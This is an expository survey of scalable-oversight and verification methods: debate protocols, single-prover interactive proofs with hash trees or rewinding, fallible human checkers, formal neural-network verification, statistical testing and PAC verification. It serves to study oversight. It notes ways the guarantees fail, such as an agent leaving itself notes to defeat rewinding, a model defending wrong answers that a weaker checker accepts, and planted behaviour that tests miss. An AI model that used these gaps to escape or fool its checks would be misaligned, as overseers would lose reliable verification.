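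If each claim splits into $q$ subclaims and inputs have length $n$, Bob needs on the order of $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$ operations, each of which may consult a copy of Alice. The protocol's achievement is that this number doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are, but it can still be large. For $q = 10$, the factor $2^{3q}$ is about a billion. With $\rho = 2$ and ten levels, the reward at stake is 1/2,048, so $\eta$ has to be smaller than that and $1/\eta^2$ is above four million. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find him. The guarantee holds only on average over questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's.

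An earlier preprint, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability through conditional probabilities, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these restrictions for the same class of arguments. Alice states her answer to every subclaim. Bob solves a linear program that measures how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the result is above an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob chooses a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same linear program, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

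Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support her. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a claim chosen at random is false with probability at least 17/66. If she says that only 50 support her, a single error would reverse the majority, and she loses because her argument is too delicate. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, so hiding the error doesn't help Alice.

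Over $d$ levels, a false claim loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With five levels of 99 studies each, the argument has about 9.5 billion final subclaims. Yet a false conclusion loses a single debate with probability at least 1/882, and it loses at least one of about 4,060 debates with probability 99%. These bounds hold for every question, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

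Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses the person only as a source of answers. When every step has sensitivity at least $\rho$, Bob and the judge together need on the order of $\rho^d$ answers. This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks only once but Bob goes through the entire argument. If every part of an argument has to be true, $\rho^d$ is the number of its final subclaims, so checking only a small fraction of them isn't enough. Mathematical proofs have this form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest settling mathematical subclaims with Lean and using debate for evidence that accumulates.

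### One prover instead of two

Every form of debate relies on one of the two systems arguing for the truth. Chen and colleagues object that one system may be more capable than the other and that both may be dishonest, so they return to a single prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such protocol can cover every computation that uses an oracle. For example, if the result depends on all of the oracle's million answers being right, a verifier who checks only a few will miss an error.

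Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocol applies only to robust computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Here the oracle is a person. The prover lists every question and answer and commits to the list with a hash tree. It then gives a short proof that these answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier opens random entries in the list and asks the person those questions to check the answers. If the output is wrong, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers must be wrong, so for $\varepsilon = 5\%$, 90 random checks find an error with probability 99%. Computations that aren't robust can sometimes be made robust by rephrasing each question or taking the majority view of several people.

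Robustness is a special case of the stability in Li and colleagues' protocol, with $\rho$ at most about $1/\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for computations that aren't robust. It needs only one oracle answer but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put in that form, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that human judgement can be, since one would essentially need to read the code that implements it.

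The hash tree makes the protocol depend on cryptography. Chen, Kalai and Xi have a version without cryptography, but its verifier's work grows with the size and depth of the computation. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more efficient method that relies on rewinding the AI prover. Whoever runs a model can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. This has the same effect as a commitment.

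The verifier reads the description of the computation once. After that, it takes time nearly proportional to the input and output lengths plus $1/\varepsilon$, and asks roughly $1/\varepsilon$ questions. The prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. In a test, Guan and colleagues replaced the person with a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. For computations with between 256 and 67 million oracle calls, the verifier made about 76 calls, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. So few calls are enough only because these computations tolerate many wrong answers. Verification became faster than direct computation once the computation had around seven million calls, and for the largest computation it took an eighth of the time.

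The guarantee no longer holds if the prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file or send a message could leave itself a note about the earlier questions.

In this table, $T$ is the number of steps in the full computation and $n$ is the input length. The entries omit constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Protocol | Provers | Work for the provers | Work for the verifier and the person | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
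|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-proving model | 1 | An answer and a proof | One run of the verifier, no person | Exact specification | No prover can pass off a wrong answer; proofs succeed on average |
| Debate (2018) | 2 | Unlimited | Polynomial time, one answer | One debater is honest and can find any error | Correct side wins, for all of PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 2 | About $T$ steps each | One disputed step; one answer, or about $K^2$ if answers vary | One honest debater; argument short enough to write out | Correct side wins |
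| Prover-estimator debate | 2 | Bob: $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$ operations | One answer per debate | Stable argument; training finds a good Bob | Honesty pays on average |
| Li and colleagues' debate | 2 | $dq$ subclaims per debate for Alice | $\rho^d \log n$ debates, one answer each | Stable argument; Bob follows the rules | Catches a wrong answer to any question |
| Single prover with a hash tree | 1 | Polynomial | $n + 1/\varepsilon$ steps, $1/\varepsilon$ answers | Robust computation; secure hash function | Sound against provers with realistic computing power |
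| Rewinding | 1 | Proportional to the computation | Input and output length plus $1/\varepsilon$ steps, $1/\varepsilon$ answers | Robust computation; no memory survives a rewind | Sound against every prover that the verifier can rewind |

### Checkers who make mistakes

The protocols that consult a person all define correctness by that person's answers. If people reliably misjudge some kind of passage, a protocol can work perfectly and still approve a bad contract. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies claims whose truth doesn't depend on the person, who acts as the verifier and sometimes makes mistakes when checking.

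Their main example is a conference schedule. A language model claims that it has no conflicts, which amounts to a list of $J$ requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organizer repeatedly draws a requirement at random and compares the relevant entries. If the schedule has a conflict, a correct check misses it with probability at most $q = 1 - 1/J$. If the organizer performs each check correctly with probability at least $c$, a false claim passes with probability at most

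$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q).$$

The organizer starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$ after each pass, and rejects the schedule after any failure. The organizer accepts only when the score reaches 20, which limits the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. If the claim is false, the score can't grow on average, so it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, however the model answers and whenever the organizer stops.

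Guaranteeing that true claims are accepted is harder. If the model answers each question adequately with probability at least $a$, a true claim passes $k$ rounds with probability at least $(ac)^k$. With 100 requirements and $c = 0.9$, the organizer needs 332 passes. Even if the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a perfect schedule is $0.9^{332}$, less than one in a quadrillion. To guarantee a 90% chance, the organizer could make a mistake in only about one check in 2,800.

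Several small checks can still be better than one large check if each is informative. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check a matrix product with the same total effort. The goal is to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones. Multiplying the matrices again would be a perfect check if done without error, but they assume that the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time and so could accept 6.2% of wrong products. Five rounds of Freivalds' test, each done correctly about 99.1% of the time, reduce this to 3.3% and accept at least 91.1% of correct products. The reliability figures are illustrative, and direct multiplication also meets both targets if it is assumed to be half as demanding.

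Nobody has yet measured these error rates for people. In earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments but disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also report simulations in which a second language model questioned the first and decided whether to accept its answer. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers unchanged, and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to the science questions, Haiku accepted it in 6% of runs, and in 9% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model.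 Haiku chose its own questions, and the probability that any of them would expose an error is unknown, so the theorems don't apply to these conversations.

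## Verifying a trained model rather than one answer

The protocols in the previous section check one answer at a time. Even a self-proving model, as Amit and colleagues define it, proves only that its answer to a particular question is right. Before people deploy a model, they often want to know whether it will behave well on every input it might receive. For example, a network that helps an aircraft avoid collisions should never give the all-clear when another plane is close and heading straight for the aircraft.

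Suppose a fast program can check whether the output $y$ is acceptable for the input $x$. To check one answer of a model $N$, we run that program once on $x$ and $N(x)$. To verify the model, we must show that the program accepts $x$ and $N(x)$ for every $x$. Even if each check is easy, this is a "for all" claim, like those in coNP.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for settling such claims about programs. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have. Henry Rice's proof, from the early 1950s, relies on the halting problem. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack" would also solve the halting problem. Given any program $P$, we could write a new one that runs $P$ with its output switched off and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when $P$ halts.

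Unlike programs in general, a standard neural network carries out the same fixed list of arithmetic steps on every input, so it always stops. If its inputs also have a fixed size and precision, there are only finitely many of them, and an algorithm could try them all. Rice's theorem can apply when a network runs in a loop with unlimited memory, because such a system can sometimes run any program.

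Trying every input is possible only in principle. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so there are about $10^{7398}$ such images. Even changing each number in a single image by at most 1 gives about $10^{1466}$ possibilities.

### Finding a violation is NP-complete

Many neural networks alternate between weighted sums and the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied how to find a violation in such a network, meaning an input in a permitted range that leads to a forbidden output. Linear inequalities describe both the range and the forbidden outputs. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a violating input is a certificate that a verifier can check by running the network.

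To show that the problem is NP-hard, Katz and colleagues turn a 3-SAT formula into a network that counts satisfied clauses. If the three terms of a clause have the values $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, each 0 or 1, the network computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 0 if all three terms are false and 1 otherwise. For "not $x$" it uses $1 - x$. Adding up the values of $y$ for the four-clause formula $F$ from earlier gives 4 for the assignment 1, 1, 0, 1 and 3 for 0, 0, 1, 0, which breaks one clause. $F$ is satisfiable exactly when some input of 0s and 1s gives 4.

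But a network also accepts fractions. If every variable is one half, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied, even in an unsatisfiable formula. To prevent this, we can give the network another output for each variable,

$$x - \max(0,\ 2x - 1),$$

which is the distance from $x$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and count an input as a violation only if all these distances are 0. The gadget printed in the *Reluplex* paper for this step also lets one half through, but this version repairs the proof.

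The claim that a network has no violation is therefore coNP-complete. A single input can refute it, but unless NP equals coNP, some true claims of this kind have no short proof.

### What verification tools can do

The most successful tools compute bounds on a network's output and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term can be as large as 1, so bounding them separately shows only that the output is at most 2. If we split the range at 0, one of the terms is 0 in each half, so the output is at most 1. With $n$ ReLUs there can be $2^n$ cases, one for each combination of ReLUs that receive positive inputs, and each case is a linear program. Good bounds can settle huge numbers of these cases at once.

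Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. They proved several safety properties and also found an input on which a network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce. Some of the original questions took days to answer, and a few runs never finished. At the latest annual competition for such tools, three programs answered all 186 standard questions within the limit of about two minutes per question.

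Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved there was no violation in 1,982 cases and found a violation in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its two developers wrote with Claude Code in two months, solved 3,108.

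| Networks | Parameters | Questions α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Two image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

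A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound. The questions also differ in difficulty. Some VGG16 questions allow changes to only a single pixel, while the transformer set leaves out questions that a simple method could settle.

Most questions about image classifiers concern tiny changes to one picture. In the transformer questions, each colour value may change by at most 1/255 of its range. A proof covers every altered version of that picture, including any an attacker might choose, but no other pictures. Nobody knows how to define the set of all cat pictures with inequalities. Large language models also have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

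The scoring reflects the difference between NP and coNP. A tool that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input. A report of no violation comes with no evidence, and normally gets full marks unless another tool produces a counterexample. A program called ACT reported no violation for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner could settle. No other tool contradicted it, but this is weak evidence that ACT was right, because the designers had removed the questions where a standard search found a violation. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a program can check, like those SAT solvers already provide.

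Rounding also complicates verification, because many tools model the network with exact arithmetic, while the network people run rounds its numbers. The difference can change the result when an output is close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden outputs.

### What 3,000 tests show

When a proof is out of reach, we can test the model on random inputs. Suppose we draw 3,000 inputs from the same distribution that the model will face in use, and it handles them all correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this is

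$$(1 - p)^{3000},$$

which falls below 5% once $p$ is above 0.0998%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, $n$ tests without a failure give a limit of about $3/n$, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million tests.

The size of the model makes no difference to this calculation, which is a great advantage over formal verification, but the guarantee is much weaker. A model that fails 0.1% of the time and answers a million questions a day makes about 1,000 mistakes daily. The confidence level also holds only if nobody used the tests to choose the model. About one in 20 models with a failure rate of 0.1% will pass, so a developer who tries 100 of them can expect about five to pass. To keep the guarantee, the developer has to test the chosen model again on new inputs.

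Random tests are unlikely to catch rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, 3,000 random tests have only about a three in a million chance of finding a failure. Yet over a billion uses, the model has about a 63% chance of failing at least once.

An attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail, so a low failure rate on random inputs offers little protection. Even a deliberate search can miss violations. One set of competition questions contains violations that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, but PyRAT, which came third overall, found only seven. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find some kinds of planted behaviour.

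The limit also stops applying if the inputs change. One of the traffic-sign networks in the competition classifies 96% of German signs correctly, but only 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese ones, counting only types of sign that also occur in the German data. Suppose a model fails on every input of a kind that makes up 0.05% of the test distribution, which gives it a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If that kind later makes up 20% of the inputs, the model will fail 20% of the time.

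### Is this model close to the best available?

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller who asks $1 million for a model that is right 80% of the time. The buyer can check the 80% with random tests, but also wants to know whether a much better model is possible. A proof that the seller trained the model correctly wouldn't answer that question, because correct training on poor data can still produce a poor model.

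Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, gave the problem an exact form. Labelled examples $(x, y)$ come from an unknown distribution, and the loss $L(h)$ of a model $h$ is the probability that $h(x) \ne y$. Given a class $\mathcal{H}$ of models, the buyer should accept $h$ only if

$$L(h) \le \min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} L(f) + \varepsilon.$$

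An honest seller must convince the buyer with high probability, and no seller, however powerful, should be able to pass off a model that breaks this condition. Both sides can draw examples from the distribution and exchange messages. This is called PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", the standard model of learning. It is useful when the buyer needs fewer or cheaper examples to verify a model than to train one.

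The amount of data needed for learning depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. If the buyer knows that the class contains a perfect model, the smallest loss is 0, so verification only requires estimating $L(h)$, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Learning takes at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples. For $d$ equal to a million and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, verification takes 400 examples and learning takes at least 20 million, ignoring constants.

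Without such a guarantee, the buyer also needs evidence that every other model in the class is worse or only slightly better. The seller can sometimes supply it. For example, suppose each rule in the class calls a patient ill if a test score is above some cutoff. Suppose also that 10% of all patients are ill but score below 0.3, and another 10% are healthy but score above 0.6. A cutoff below 0.6 misjudges everyone in the healthy group, and a cutoff of 0.6 or higher misjudges everyone in the ill group. Every cutoff therefore has a loss of at least 10%, so a rule with a loss of 12% is within two percentage points of the best. The seller only has to point out the two groups, and the buyer can check their sizes with a modest number of examples.

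Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with $d$ separate cutoffs, each for a different range of scores. The seller describes $d$ pairs of groups. Checking each pair separately would take about as much data as learning, but the buyer can check them all together with roughly $\sqrt{d}$ examples by counting coincidences. For instance, if a seller claims that 10,000 categories are equally common, 1,000 examples should contain about 50 pairs from the same category. If only half the categories occurred, there would be about 100. The buyer gets a slightly weaker guarantee, that the loss is at most twice the smallest possible plus $\varepsilon$. Without the seller's help, even this weaker guarantee would take close to $d$ examples.

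In other classes, verification saves almost no data. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every model labels exactly half of the possible inputs 0 and the other half 1. If the correct label is always 1, the best model is the one whose 0s fall on the least common inputs, and the buyer has to find out how common the inputs are to recognize it. This takes on the order of $d$ examples, about as many as learning. According to Shafer, later work shows that for every class the buyer needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ examples if there is no promise of a perfect model. As $d$ grows, verification can therefore reduce the data from about $d$ examples to about $\sqrt{d}$ at best. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is closely related to the general problem of testing whether data come from a claimed distribution.

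The buyer can also use data that is easier to collect. Some models are easy to learn if we can choose inputs and have them labelled, as in an experiment, but seem hard to learn from random examples. For one large class that includes decision trees, the buyer needs only random examples and can have the seller label the chosen inputs. The buyer chooses these inputs using the method that Goldreich and Levin used to find hidden bits, and arranges them so that the random examples already reveal some of the labels, which exposes a seller who lies. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for further classes of yes-or-no functions.

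All these classes are much simpler than the networks people buy today. The guarantee is also an average over one distribution, so, like random testing, it doesn't rule out errors on inputs that are rare, chosen by an attacker or drawn from a changed distribution.

### Two competing provers

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) let the buyer question two provers, at least one of whom is honest, to decide which of two models is more accurate. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer takes an expensive laboratory experiment.

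Without help, the buyer would need on the order of a million labelled examples to compare the two error rates to within 0.1 percentage points. With two provers, the buyer can send them the inputs and ask for both models' predictions and the correct answers. If the provers disagree anywhere, the buyer checks one disputed value with a single experiment and from then on believes the prover who was right about it.

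Very accurate models are harder to compare. Suppose one yes-or-no model errs on one input in a billion and another errs on two in a billion, and they never err on the same input. A million random inputs would almost certainly contain no errors by either model. But the models disagree on three inputs in a billion, and the less accurate one is wrong in two thirds of those cases. If the buyer could draw inputs at random from the disagreements alone, a few dozen would usually be enough to tell which model is more accurate.

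The provers can supply inputs on which the models disagree. The buyer picks a random number $r$ and asks for the $r$th such input. The provers must agree on how many disagreements come before it to confirm its position. If their counts differ, repeated halving narrows the dispute to a single input that the buyer can check, as in debate. For models with a simple right-or-wrong loss, Canetti and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the buyer chooses a model whose loss is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the smaller one, while looking up only one correct answer. With a single prover, the buyer would need the correct answer for almost every possible input.

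This precision requires the buyer to know the distribution of inputs, not just have samples from it. It can also require exponential work from the provers, who may have to check every possible input to count the disagreements. Any general protocol with this precision must involve very heavy work, because people could use it to solve problems such as 3-SAT. Provers who already know a lot about the models can sometimes do much less. The protocol only compares the two models, so the one it selects may still be too inaccurate to use.
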